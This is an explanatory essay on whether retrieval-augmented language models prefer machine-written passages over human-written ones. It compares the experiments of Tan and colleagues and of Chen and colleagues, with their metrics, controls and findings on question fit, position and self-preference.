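# Do language models prefer machine-written sources to human-written ones?

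## How retrieved passages become answers, and how a preference between them is measured

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Chatbots with web search work this way, and so do many assistants that companies run over their own files. The method gives a model access to facts too recent or obscure for it to have learned in training.

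Until a few years ago, people had written nearly all the text that such a system could retrieve. Many passages are now machine-written, meaning that a language model either rewrote a human text or composed the passage from scratch. Researchers disagree about how this affects the answers. Some argue that the answering model favors machine-written passages even when they are wrong, while others argue that it follows facts and relevance and that authorship in itself matters little. ("Favor" and "preference" here describe a tendency in a model's output, without implying taste or intention.) Much of the disagreement comes from how each side made its passages and how it measured preference.

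### From question to answer

One example question in *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan et al., 2024) is what the Allies in World War I called the defence line that the Germans knew as the Siegfried Line. The correct answer is the Hindenburg Line.

The question goes first to the retriever, the search component that picks candidate passages from a collection. Some retrievers score a passage by the words it shares with the question, with rare words counting for more; BM25 is the standard formula. Others turn the question and every passage into lists of numbers and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, used the second kind to search about 92 million Wikipedia paragraphs. They took the 100 best matches for each question and kept the first five distinct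 pages. For the Siegfried question, the retriever in Tan and colleagues' experiment returned a Wikipedia passage about how the British called the line the Hindenburg Line and the other Allies adopted the name.

Many systems then add a reranker, a second, slower model that reorders the retriever's candidates. A "pointwise" reranker scores each passage separately. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) imitated this step in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* by having a model rate, from 1 to 5, how suitable a passage was for answering the question.

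The remaining passages go to the reader, the language model that reads them along with the question and writes the answer. Suppose the collection also holds the machine-written passage on the Siegfried Line from Tan and colleagues' example. It gives the Allied name as the "Westwall" and dates the construction to 1936–1940, which confuses the line with a later one. The reader then has two passages that give different answers, and it has to write a single answer.

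Authorship could affect both which passages the system fetches and which of those the reader uses. Source bias, for instance, is the tendency of a retriever to rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same content. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates these effects by measuring the machine-written share of the whole pool, of the top ten results, and of the documents that the answer cites. An increase from the pool to the top ten comes from the search stage, while an increase from the top ten to the citations comes from the reader, or at least from something after retrieval.

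The model that writes the answer has plenty of room to choose which retrieved documents to cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in traces of real use, AI assistants cited between 1.7% and 34.0% of their search results, depending on the platform. Newer systems also let the model run several searches before it answers. In an experiment in *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), an agent built on GPT-5.4 saw a median of twelve documents per question and cited six.

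### Perplexity

Both sides of the dispute need some way to describe how machine prose differs from human prose when the content is the same. The usual one is perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a particular language model. The model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. For a text of $N$ words,

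$$\text{perplexity} = P(w_1 w_2 \dots w_N)^{-1/N}.$$

The $N$th root removes the effect of length, and the minus sign reverses the scale, so a lower perplexity means a more predictable text. If every word in a four-word text has probability 1/4, the text has probability 1/256, and its perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The uncertainty at each step is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words.

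Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* illustrates this with the text "red red red red blue". Its perplexity is 3 under a model that gives red, green and blue a probability of one third each, and 1.89 under a model that gives red a probability of 80% and the other two colors 10% each.

Machine-written text usually scores lower than human text, in large part because of how models pick words. At each step a model has a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and the common selection rules discard the unlikely ones before drawing. "Top-k" sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable words, and "nucleus" sampling keeps the smallest set of top words whose probabilities add up to some total, such as 0.9. People have no such cutoff when they write. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written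 fiction, news and encyclopedia articles through five open models and counted the tokens (words and word-pieces) that these rules would have excluded. They found that about 18% were excluded with $k=10$, and about 8% with $k=50$ or a nucleus of 0.9.

The human writer's word was usually the model's first or second guess, but occasionally it ranked much lower. These unlikely words can raise perplexity considerably. In a ten-word text where nine words have probability 1/4 and one has probability 1/4096, the perplexity is 8, twice what it would be without the unlikely word.

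Machine text has lower perplexity than human text on average, but the two overlap a great deal. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) scored 200 samples with GPT-2, an early and small OpenAI model, and reports an average perplexity of 40.0 for human text and 30.2 for machine text. The standard deviations are 19.3 and 12.2, so a single passage's score is weak evidence of who wrote it. The machine texts in that sample were more predictable but not more repetitive, since they compressed slightly less well than the human ones. The gap remains when the facts stay the same. Chen and colleagues had two models rewrite human passages without changing the information, and average perplexity on one dataset fell from 36.1 to 24.7 for one model's rewrites and 19.4 for the other's.

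### Three ways to read off a preference

A reader model outputs an answer with no record of which passage produced it. Experimenters have found three ways around this problem.

One is to give the reader two passages that support different answers and see which answer comes out. Tan and colleagues took a retrieved passage and a machine-written one for each question and had the reader answer from each passage alone. They kept a question only if each answer appeared word for word in its passage and exactly one of the two was correct. Then they showed the reader both passages together and matched the new answer against the two earlier ones. If $g$ is the share of answers that match the generated passage and $r$ the share that match the retrieved one, their score is

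$$\text{DiffGR} = \frac{g - r}{g + r},$$

which runs from −1 (always the retrieved passage) to 1 (always the generated one). With 70% of answers matching the generated passage and 20% the retrieved one, it comes to 0.56. On questions where only the retrieved passage is right, an ideal reader would score −1.

This is the most direct of the three methods because it looks at what the reader model does, but it covers only questions where the passages lead to different answers. With GPT-4 as both writer and reader, 1,883 of the 12,367 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, remained. Chen and colleagues avoided this loss by having a model invent a false answer of the same form as the true one and swapping it into the passages, so that any passage could exist in a true and a false version.

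When both passages give the same answer, the answer cannot be traced to one of them, so Chen and colleagues prompted the model to state, after its answer, which passage the answer came from, "1 or 2". This allows a test in which correctness cannot favor either passage. But the model's report cannot be checked, because either passage could have supplied the answer.

The last method counts citations. If six of the ten passages the reader receives are machine-written, it shows no preference when they collect 60% of the citations and a preference for them when they collect 80%. Yu and colleagues use a version of this method when they compare the top-ten share with the citation share. Counting citations suits realistic systems with many passages and long answers, where tracing one short answer would miss most of what happens. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution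 Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, used citations for a different test. They labeled each document "Human" or "LLM" and then swapped the labels without changing the text, which separates the effect of declared authorship from the effect of the writing.

Citations are a noisy measure of preference. When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated answers from identical inputs, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a given document changed. A raw comparison of citation shares also reflects other differences between the cited documents, such as their place in the list. A citation shows which source gets the credit, but the model may have drawn the fact from another passage or from its training.

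### What a fair comparison holds equal

Suppose a reader chooses the machine-written passage in 70 of 100 pairs. We can attribute that to authorship only if the passages in each pair match in every other respect that could affect the choice, but machine-written passages tend to differ from human ones in several respects at once.

Rewriting can change the content. Ross and colleagues measured what they call answer retention, which is whether a document that contained the answer still supports it after a model rewrites it. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, kept the answer in 94.4% of its section-by-section summaries and 99.2% of its paraphrases. When the answer is lost, a reader that chooses the human original is responding to its content, but the experiment would record a preference for human writing.

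Correctness can have the opposite effect. Yu and colleagues built a pool of machine-written articles by merging real web pages. A judging model rated 66.8% of the articles correct, against 51.7% of the original pages. A reader that was merely good at spotting true claims would therefore cite these machine-written articles more often.

Length is easier to fix. Without a length limit, the models in Tan and colleagues' experiment wrote passages of more than 250 words, while the retrieved ones ran to about 100, and a longer passage has more room for a sentence that fits the question. Adding a limit to the prompt brought the average difference below 3%. The human passages were still cut off, though, because retrieval systems commonly split articles into blocks of fixed size. The Wikipedia passage on the Siegfried Line, for example, stops in the middle of a sentence, while the machine-written one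 is a complete short essay.

The order of the passages also matters a good deal. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 drew on whichever passage came first in 64% to 69% of cases. An experiment that always put the machine-written passage first would therefore find a preference for it even if authorship had no effect. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of how five models chose between human and machine prose, shows that position alone shifted the share of choices a text received by up to 0.42. Experimenters can correct for this by randomizing the order or running each pair in both orders. *What Gets Cited* (2026) runs each pair in both orders and also varies only one factor between the passages, replacing brands and publishers with invented names so that a famous name cannot affect the choice.

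How closely each passage matches the question is harder to equalize. The machine-written passage on the Siegfried Line opens by repeating the question almost word for word, with the answer filled in. The Wikipedia passage gives the answer in its third sentence, which refers to the subject as "it". Across one of Tan and colleagues' datasets, the word overlap between passage and question averaged 0.37 for generated passages and 0.18 for retrieved ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. A reader that picks the passage closest to the question will choose the machine-written one more often, and would do so even if a person had written that passage.

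Prior knowledge, meaning what a model can answer from its training alone, can also affect the measurement. A passage that a model wrote from memory repeats what the model learned in training, so a model that agrees with the passage may only be agreeing with its own memory. This could also produce self-preference, a model's tendency to favor text that it wrote itself, without any sensitivity to style. Tan and colleagues therefore kept only questions on which the retrieved passage, the generated passage and the unaided model gave three different answers. Chen and colleagues asked each model every question five times without passages and reported results separately for questions it always, sometimes or never got right. GPT-3.5 answered 44% of the Natural Questions items correctly all five times. *Where's Waldo?* (2026), a study of conflicting documents in different languages, uses the strictest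 filter, keeping only facts that postdate a model's training data and that the model gets wrong unaided. On average, 23.8% of the questions passed.

### Paraphrased and question-tailored passages

Much of the dispute depends on how the machine-written passages were produced. A paraphrased passage restates the content of a human-written one. A question-tailored passage is one that a model writes to answer a particular question.

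Chen and colleagues made both paraphrases and question-tailored passages from the same material. One of their human passages describes Meat Loaf's 1977 album *Bat Out of Hell*, and the question is when it came out. For the paraphrase, they asked the model to rewrite the passage in its own style and keep the information. The result includes the original's sales figure of 43 million copies, the ranking of 343rd on *Rolling Stone*'s list and the composer's debt to Wagner. For the question-tailored passage, they gave the model only the question and the answer and asked for 100 words. That passage gives the release date in its first sentence, leaves out the sales and the ranking, and adds hit songs that are not in the human passage.

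A paraphrase keeps the content nearly the same, and with it the correctness and most of the fit to the question, so a preference between the paraphrase and the original is a preference for wording. A passage tailored to the question differs from the human-written one in wording, content and, above all, fit, any of which could explain a preference for it. Tan and colleagues tailored passages by giving the model the question without the answer, so the passages contain any mistakes the model makes, such as the Westwall. Chen and colleagues supplied the correct answer.

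Paraphrases isolate one variable, but they aren't simply the better test, because publishers and attackers have little reason to restate an existing page sentence by sentence when they can ask a model for a page that answers a popular query. The evidence for a bias toward machine-written passages comes mainly from passages tailored to the question, including Tan and colleagues'. Studies that find no such bias have mainly used paraphrases and other rewrites of human text, though Chen and colleagues also ran a small side experiment on 100 tailored passages. Yu and colleagues' pool falls between the two types, since its articles merge several human pages on the same query and include the search terms most likely to get them retrieved.

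## The case that readers favor machine-written passages even when they are wrong

The strongest evidence for this position is still *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, the 2024 experiment behind the Siegfried Line example. Tan and colleagues gave a model two passages that disagreed, one from Wikipedia and one machine-written, on questions where only the Wikipedia passage was right. The model had already answered each question correctly from the Wikipedia passage alone, but with the false passage beside it, it got about four in five wrong. The models tested are now old. They were mid-2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and two small versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Researchers have since run related tests on much newer models.

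The experiment grew out of attempts to make models answer questions better. In *Generate rather than Retrieve*, Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022) skipped the search step and had a model write a background document for each question, then answer from it. These documents contained the correct answer more often than the top documents a retriever found. On TriviaQA, an early OpenAI model scored 59.0% with its own documents and 53.8% with documents from a trained retriever. On Natural Questions, the retrieved documents did slightly better, 29.1% to 28.0%. Combining the two kinds of document improved the results further, and other researchers built hybrid systems that did this. Tan and colleagues noticed that the hybrids sometimes failed on questions that the same model had answered correctly from the retrieved passage alone.

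### Building the conflicts

They started with 12,367 questions from Natural Questions and 20,150 from TriviaQA. For each one, a retriever called Contriever supplied the best-matching Wikipedia passage, a 100-word block with the article's title in front. The format follows *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020), which split the English Wikipedia into 21 million such blocks.

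A language model then wrote the rival passage from memory, given only the question. The prompt asked for a background context "from Wikipedia" and set a target length to match the retrieved passages. GPT-4 kept to the target. For the other models, the researchers tried several targets and used the one that brought the passages closest to the retrieved ones in length.

GPT-4 both wrote the generated passages and answered the questions. Filtering for conflicts left 1,120 Natural Questions items on which only the generated passage was right and 763 on which only the retrieved passage was right. GPT-4 then answered each question again with both passages shown in random order and random sampling turned off.

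### What the readers answered

The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly when given both passages. In every row, the same model wrote and read the generated passages.

| Model | Natural Questions, generated passage right | Natural Questions, retrieved passage right | TriviaQA, generated passage right | TriviaQA, retrieved passage right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.34% | 17.69% | 94.57% | 19.09% |
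| GPT-3.5 | 91.85% | 14.94% | 94.14% | 18.52% |
| Llama 2 13B | 90.22% | 18.64% | 92.12% | 20.28% |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.77% | 21.51% | 81.17% | 22.16% |

When the generated passage was right, the models scored between about 70% and 95%. When the retrieved passage was right, no model got above 22.16%, although choosing a passage by coin flip would have given about 50%. A more capable model didn't help: GPT-4 did slightly worse than Llama 2 7B on the questions where Wikipedia was right. (Each model had its own set of conflicts, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.)

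Correctness did have some influence. On Natural Questions, GPT-4's answer matched the generated passage 91% of the time when the passage was right, and still matched it 74% of the time when the passage was wrong.

One possible defense of the models is that the generated passages were right more often than the retrieved ones, in 59% of GPT-4's conflicts on Natural Questions and 72% on TriviaQA. The scores in the table imply that GPT-4, given both passages, answered about 1,158 of its 1,883 Natural Questions conflicts correctly. Always relying on the retrieved passage would have given 763 correct answers, and always relying on the generated one would have given 1,120. Having both passages helped GPT-4 overall, but its choices between them were barely better than always trusting the generated one.

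The defense fails when the model writing the passages is weak. With Llama 2 7B writing and GPT-4 reading, the generated passage was wrong in 73% of the Natural Questions conflicts, but GPT-4 still preferred it. When the retrieved passage was right and GPT-4's unaided answer matched neither passage, GPT-4 gave the generated passage's wrong answer 62% of the time and the retrieved passage's correct answer 26%.

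### Checks on the setup

For most of the remaining tests Tan and colleagues used only the questions on which the retrieved passage was right, and reported DiffGR, the score that runs from −1 (always the retrieved passage) to 1 (always the generated one). For GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, again leaving out questions where its unaided answer matched either passage, the shares were 67.83% and 12.91%:

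$$\text{DiffGR} = \frac{67.83 - 12.91}{67.83 + 12.91} = \frac{54.92}{80.74} \approx 0.68.$$

A score of 0.68 means that, among the answers that matched one of the two passages, 84% matched the false one.

DiffGR leaves out answers that match neither passage, which were about 19% of the total here. Even if all of those answers had come from the retrieved passage, the false passage would still lead by 68% to 32%.

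The order of the passages made a modest difference. With GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, DiffGR was 0.68 with the generated passage first and 0.56 with the retrieved passage first. On Natural Questions, it was 0.70 and 0.67, respectively. Some of the preference for the first passage probably comes from the general position effect, but the model favored the generated passage in either order.

A poor retriever could also produce this pattern by returning barely usable passages. To test this, Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B and three sources of Wikipedia passages. DiffGR was 0.50 with Contriever, 0.51 with BM25 and 0.47 with passages that human annotators had marked as containing the answer, so better retrieval hardly reduced the preference. However, the human-chosen passages came from the dataset of Karpukhin and colleagues, who had replaced each annotated passage with the matching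 100-word block from their own collection. The test therefore compared good fragments with complete machine-written texts.

The last check varied which model wrote the passages. Each of the four models read passages by all four, and DiffGR was positive for all sixteen reader-writer pairs on Natural Questions. After removing questions that matched the reader's unaided answer, DiffGR ranged from 0.31, for Llama 2 7B reading GPT-3.5's passages, to 0.68, for GPT-3.5 reading its own. The preference therefore extends to passages written by other models.

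The preference was usually stronger for passages the reader model had written itself. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* recalculates the average DiffGR from the published figures as 0.595 for a reader's own passages and 0.447 for other models' passages, and notes that agreement with the reader's own memory could account for the gap. The filtered figures, which give some idea of how much memory contributes, average 0.57 for own passages and 0.47 for others, so the gap shrinks by about a third.

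### The search for a cause

Tan and colleagues first tested whether memory could explain the preference as a whole. A year earlier, in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had described what they called confirmation bias in language models. A model usually accepted a single passage that contradicted its answer from memory, but when given two passages, one on each side, it tended to favor the one that agreed with its memory. Since generated passages come from a model's memory, this bias might explain the whole result.

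To test whether confirmation bias was the cause, the researchers kept only the questions on which the reader's unaided answer differed from the answers in both passages. For GPT-3.5, this reduced 857 Natural Questions conflicts to 457. If confirmation bias were the cause, DiffGR should have dropped sharply, but it rose from 0.66 to 0.68. With Llama 2 13B reading its own passages, it fell from 0.60 to 0.58, and the other combinations changed about as little. The readers returned to their unaided answers in only about 1% to 3% of cases.

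This rules out the simple version of the explanation, in which the reader picks whichever passage repeats its own first answer. Memory could still influence the choice, because the filter removes only one remembered answer per question. Suppose a model, without any passage, gives one city a probability of 40% and another 35%. It will name the first city, and a passage naming the second will pass the filter, even though the model was already close to giving that answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found across twelve models and more than ten million trials that a proposed answer was more persuasive the more probable the model had rated it beforehand. Models also adopted their own characteristic errors more readily than errors from other sources. The study tested proposed answers, such as those from a tool or a user, rather than competing passages,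 so the result doesn't transfer directly. But it suggests that the reader's memory gave the false passages in Tan and colleagues' experiment some support that the filter missed, especially when the reader had written them.

The second explanation is similarity to the question. Yu, Iter and colleagues had noted that a model writes its document with the question in view at every word, which makes the document more specific to the question than anything a retriever is likely to find. Tan and colleagues measured this in two ways. One counts shared words, and the generated passages had about twice the overlap on TriviaQA. The other, BERTScore, uses a language model to compare meanings, and gave 0.90 for generated passages and 0.86 for retrieved ones. For each question they then computed

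$$\Delta\text{sim} = \frac{\text{sim}(q, d_{\text{gen}}) - \text{sim}(q, d_{\text{ret}})}{\text{sim}(q, d_{\text{gen}}) + \text{sim}(q, d_{\text{ret}})},$$

where $q$ is the question and $d_{\text{gen}}$ and $d_{\text{ret}}$ are the two passages. They sorted the questions by this gap and divided them into five groups of equal size. In general, the larger the gap in a group, the higher its DiffGR.

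In one of their examples, the question is which city was the capital of Pakistan between 1959 and 1967, while Islamabad was under construction. The generated passage opens by repeating the dates and naming Karachi, which is wrong. The retrieved passage describes the capital's temporary move to Rawalpindi "in the early 60s" and then to Islamabad, and a reader has to work out that the move answers the question. The retrieved passage's word overlap with the question is 0.16, against 0.47 for the generated one. GPT-3.5 answered Karachi. In another example, the passage closer to the question was right. Asked for the most successful British solo artist in the United States, GPT-3.5 followed a generated passage that opened with Elton John and ignored a retrieved one about the singer Jay Sean, whose record was for "urban" artists only. Following the passage that answers the question most directly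 often works, but these readers seem to do it without much checking.

The evidence for similarity is correlational. The researchers tried to change similarity directly by having models write passages that answered a question without resembling it, but the models didn't do this reliably. The groups with large gaps may also differ in other ways, such as having more questions for which the Wikipedia block was hard to use.

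The third explanation is that the generated passages are complete, while the Wikipedia blocks break off. The researchers tested this one with an intervention, using three versions of the generated passage. The first was the usual kind, which the model wrote to the target length. For the second, the model wrote without a length limit, and the researchers cut the text at the end of a sentence near 100 words. For the third version, they cut the long text to the same length as the retrieved passage, even in mid-sentence. They kept only questions for which the three versions were about equally similar to the question. The table gives DiffGR for each version.

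| Generated passage | GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Cut at a sentence end | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Cut at a fixed length | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Cutting the generated passages short lowered DiffGR from 0.75 to 0.49 for GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, and the effect on Llama 2 13B was larger. Among answers that matched one of the passages, the share matching the false passage fell from 88% to 74% for GPT-3.5 and from 80% to 63% for Llama 2 13B. Whether the cut fell mid-sentence made almost no difference, so what mattered was whether the passage as a whole was complete. GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA was an exception, with a drop of only 0.06, though that result is based on just 181 questions.

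The test is reasonably clean, but the complete and cut passages differ in more than their endings. They came from different prompts, and the first 100 words of a long essay may contain less support for the answer than a text the model planned to be 100 words long. A natural companion test would give the retrieved passages proper endings. Tan and colleagues tried varying the retrieved passages too, but could not do so without also changing other things, such as length.

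### Authorship and fit

The experiment is strong evidence that these four readers usually follow a complete passage written for the question over a conflicting Wikipedia excerpt, even when the passage is false and they could have answered correctly from the excerpt. It is much weaker evidence that they prefer machine authorship as such, because none of the human-written passages was complete and tailored to the question, as the machine-written ones were.

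To separate authorship from fit, the experiment would also need at least a short, complete answer written by a person and a machine paraphrase of the Wikipedia block. Chen and colleagues did use paraphrases, and found that facts mattered more than authorship when the reader wrote its answer.

The truncation test comes closest to a fair comparison, and a preference for generated passages remains there, with DiffGR between 0.22 and 0.57 after the fixed-length cut. The test doesn't show that authorship causes the remaining preference, because even the cut passages were more similar to the question than the retrieved ones. For GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, their average word overlap with the question was 0.18, against 0.12 for the Wikipedia blocks. The researchers balanced similarity among the three kinds of generated passage, but not between generated and retrieved passages. Similarity could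 therefore explain the preference that remains after the cut, and no comparison in the experiment holds both similarity and completeness equal.

For someone who runs a question-answering system, the missing control matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since pages that models write for popular questions will usually have the same advantages. A filter for machine-written text would not remove a false page that a person had written in the same direct style. Splitting articles into more complete passages might help, as Tan and colleagues suggest, but it could also lead to worse retrieval and less accurate answers. Karpukhin and colleagues found that fixed-length blocks did better than natural paragraphs in both retrieval and final accuracy.

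The way the false passages were made strengthens this case. A model wrote each one as a coherent text around its own mistake, as might happen with a false page on the web. Chen and colleagues instead used the common method of swapping a wrong answer into an existing passage. Xie and colleagues found that models often resist evidence of that kind. When they replaced "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence about the US capital and its Washington Monument, ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. But when a model wrote the false evidence from scratch, the readers mostly accepted it. Experiments that swap answers may therefore overstate how well readers reject fluent falsehoods.

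The setting was also narrow. Each reader saw exactly one passage of each kind, whereas a deployed system may supply ten or more, several of which may agree with one another. The questions all had short factual answers. The harmful cases, in which GPT-4's generated passage was wrong and the retrieved one was right, were only 6% of the original Natural Questions set (763 questions). GPT-4 answered about 630 of these incorrectly, or roughly 5% of the original set.

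Newer and broader experiments show related preferences but don't settle whether machine authorship itself causes them. In the product-description tests that *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reanalyzes, models chose machine prose more often than human judges did. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and two other recent models cited pages they had written themselves far more often than those pages' share of the sources would predict. For GPT-5.2, however, machine authorship alone did not increase citations.

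## The case that readers follow facts and relevance, whoever wrote the passage

The opposing case rests mainly on experiments by Chen and colleagues, first posted in October 2024. Like Tan and colleagues, they had GPT-3.5 answer questions from Natural Questions. When given a true human-written passage and a false one it had written, GPT-3.5 followed the true one about 70% of the time. In the nearest equivalent in Tan and colleagues' experiment, it answered correctly 15% of the time. Since the readers were nearly the same and the questions came from the same source, most of that gap must come from how the two groups made the passages and selected the questions.

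On this view, a model may well score fluent machine prose higher when it is grading writing, but style should matter much less when it is looking for a date, because the useful passage is the one that contains the date.

### Six versions of every passage

Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 question-passage pairs from Natural Questions and another 1,000 from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of real search queries with matching passages. From MS MARCO they used only questions about people, places and other entities, so that the answers would be short, as in Natural Questions. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B each paraphrased the human passages, and the researchers then checked that the paraphrases were still true.

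The researchers then swapped in false answers, so each question had a true and a false version of a passage by a person, one by GPT-3.5 and one by Llama 2. They could therefore change the author and the facts separately, which Tan and colleagues' passages didn't allow.

The models often lacked the prior knowledge to answer correctly, so the passages could affect their answers. Without a passage, Llama 2 got 52% of the Natural Questions items and 56% of the MS MARCO items wrong on all five attempts, and GPT-3.5 got 37% and 48% wrong on all five.

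### Rating one passage at a time

The first phase imitated a reranker and used two prompts. One gave the model a passage with no question and asked it to score the passage from 1 to 5, taking into account "writing style and factuality". The other included the question and asked how suitable the passage was for answering it. The table gives each model's average score for its own passages minus its average score for the true human passages, so a positive number means the model scored its own text higher.

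| Model and dataset | Quality prompt, own true passages | Quality prompt, own false passages | Suitability prompt, own true passages | Suitability prompt, own false passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.07 (not significant) | −0.27 |
| GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | +0.13 | +0.06 | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.40 |
| Llama 2 70B, Natural Questions | +0.24 | +0.17 | +0.56 | +0.41 |
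| Llama 2 70B, MS MARCO | +0.37 | +0.31 | +0.23 | 0.00 |

With the quality prompt, both models scored their own text above the human text, even when their own text was false. With the suitability prompt, GPT-3.5 no longer significantly preferred its own true passages, and it scored its own false passages well below the true human ones. A slight preference is still possible, because the remaining gap of 0.07 on Natural Questions is not far from the threshold for significance with 1,000 passages per group.

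Llama 2's results fit the paper's title, *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, much less well. On MS MARCO, its preference for its own true passages shrank but remained significant. On Natural Questions, that preference more than doubled, from 0.24 to 0.56. Some of the increase arose because Llama 2's scores were more than twice as spread out under the suitability prompt. Relative to the spread, the gap was about the same under both prompts, a little over half a standard deviation. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* summarizes the paper as finding self-preference under style prompts and none under fact-centered ones, which is fair for GPT-3.5 but not for Llama 2's ratings.

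A reranker that scores its own false paraphrase 0.41 points above a true human passage could push the true passage off the reader's short list. The reader would then be unable to choose it, however well it handles conflicts.

### Answering from two passages

In the second phase, the model was given each question with two passages, in both orders, and wrote an answer. When both passages were true, neither model showed much preference for its own text. Llama 2 leaned toward the human passages, and GPT-3.5 leaned toward Llama 2's paraphrases on MS MARCO. These results rely on the model's own output to identify which passage it used.

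When one passage was true and the other false, the model's answer showed which one it had followed. The table shows how often it followed the true passage.

| Reader and dataset | Human passage true, reader's own false | Reader's own passage true, human false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, Natural Questions | 81.4% | 81.0% |
| GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | 68.7% | 69.3% |
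| Llama 2 70B, MS MARCO | 67.3% | 68.0% |

Chen and colleagues emphasize the middle column, but comparing the two columns gives better evidence for their view. If a reader tended to favor its own text, it would follow the true passage more often when it had written that passage. The two columns differ by less than one percentage point in all four rows. This is the clearest result for this position, and it comes from readers' answers rather than their self-reports.

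It is less clear that the readers were good at following facts. GPT-3.5 gave the false answer in about three cases out of ten, and its success depended heavily on what it already knew. On MS MARCO it followed the true passage 79% of the time for questions it had always answered correctly unaided, but 59.5% for questions it had always got wrong. On Natural Questions the second figure was 58.6%. Chance would give 50%, so GPT-3.5 did only slightly better than chance on the questions for which a system most needs retrieval. Llama 2 did better on such questions in Natural Questions (75.4%) but not in MS MARCO (57.2%).

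The researchers suggest that a reader that doesn't know the answer can still pick the true passage by inferring the likelier answer from patterns learned in training. The swapped-in answers may also have clashed with the sentences around them, as "London" did with the Washington Monument in Xie and colleagues' example. The figures of 67% to 81% therefore probably overstate how well these readers would resist a false page written from scratch.

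The choice of questions also favored the true passage in this experiment and worked against it in the earlier one. GPT-3.5's memory often supported the true passage here, whereas Tan and colleagues' harmful cases consisted only of questions on which a model had written a wrong passage from memory. Neither sample represents an ordinary mix of questions.

### Question fit, position and shared errors

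Several of Chen and colleagues' additional results conflict with their paper's title. The most important come from the small test with passages tailored to the question. GPT-3.5 preferred the tailored passage in 86% of cases on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO, while Llama 2 preferred it in 38% and 57%. With only 100 passages, the margin of error is about ten points, so GPT-3.5's preference is clear, but Llama 2 appears to have had none.

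GPT-3.5 had shown little preference for its own paraphrases of human passages, so machine authorship alone can't explain the 86%. The researchers attribute it to the tailored passages' high relevance to the question. That supports the claim that readers follow relevance, but it is not very reassuring, because anyone can ask a model to write a highly relevant passage.

The researchers ranked facts above authorship, but all the passages in this test were true. They never put a false passage tailored to the question against a true human-written one, so their results can't show whether facts also outweigh fit to the question. Tan and colleagues' experiment comes close to that test, and the true passage usually lost. The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. GPT-3.5 mostly ignored authorship when the passages had the same content, and in both experiments it strongly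 favored passages written for the question.

Length had little effect on the readers' choices. When the models expanded passages to at least 300 words, the readers chose the long version between 40% and 55.5% of the time, with no consistent preference for either length.

Position mattered more than authorship, especially for GPT-3.5. When GPT-3.5 read one passage of its own and one by a human, both true or both false, it used the first passage in 72% to 74% of cases and its own in 57% to 59%. Llama 2 was less sensitive to order and used the first passage about 55% of the time. A real system shows its passages in only one order, so for GPT-3.5 the retriever's ranking could easily have influenced the answer more than who wrote the passages.

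Self-preference also rose in six of eight comparisons when both passages were false. On Natural Questions, readers chose their own text in 63% to 68% of these pairs, compared with 48% to 57% of all pairs in which the passages were equally true. On MS MARCO, self-preference rose for Llama 2 and fell slightly for GPT-3.5. Chen and colleagues call the preference a potential vulnerability. It does little direct harm to accuracy, because an answer drawn from either passage would be wrong, but it does affect which error the system repeats.

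### Relevance judges and rewritten text

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested the relevance half of the claim on a somewhat newer model. It examined language models as relevance judges, which grade how well a passage answers a query so that researchers can evaluate search systems without paying people to do the grading. The study sampled 4,000 query-passage pairs, 1,000 from each of the four relevance grades that human assessors had assigned. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote every passage, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro graded both versions.

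The judge gave slightly more low grades to the rewritten passages than to the originals. A preference for machine text should have raised their grades. The researchers then had the judge score rankings sorted by the human grades, once with the original text and once with the rewritten text. They used NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top. The rankings scored 0.883 with the originals and 0.868 with the rewrites on one year's queries, and 0.818 and 0.825 on the other year's. Neither difference was significant.

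This result agrees with GPT-3.5's behavior under the suitability prompt. The rewriter and judge came from the same model family, which should have made any family preference easier to see. Balog and colleagues describe the result as preliminary and specific to this pair of models. The rewrites were plain paraphrases (the prompt was "Please rewrite the following text"), so the study doesn't test passages written for the query.

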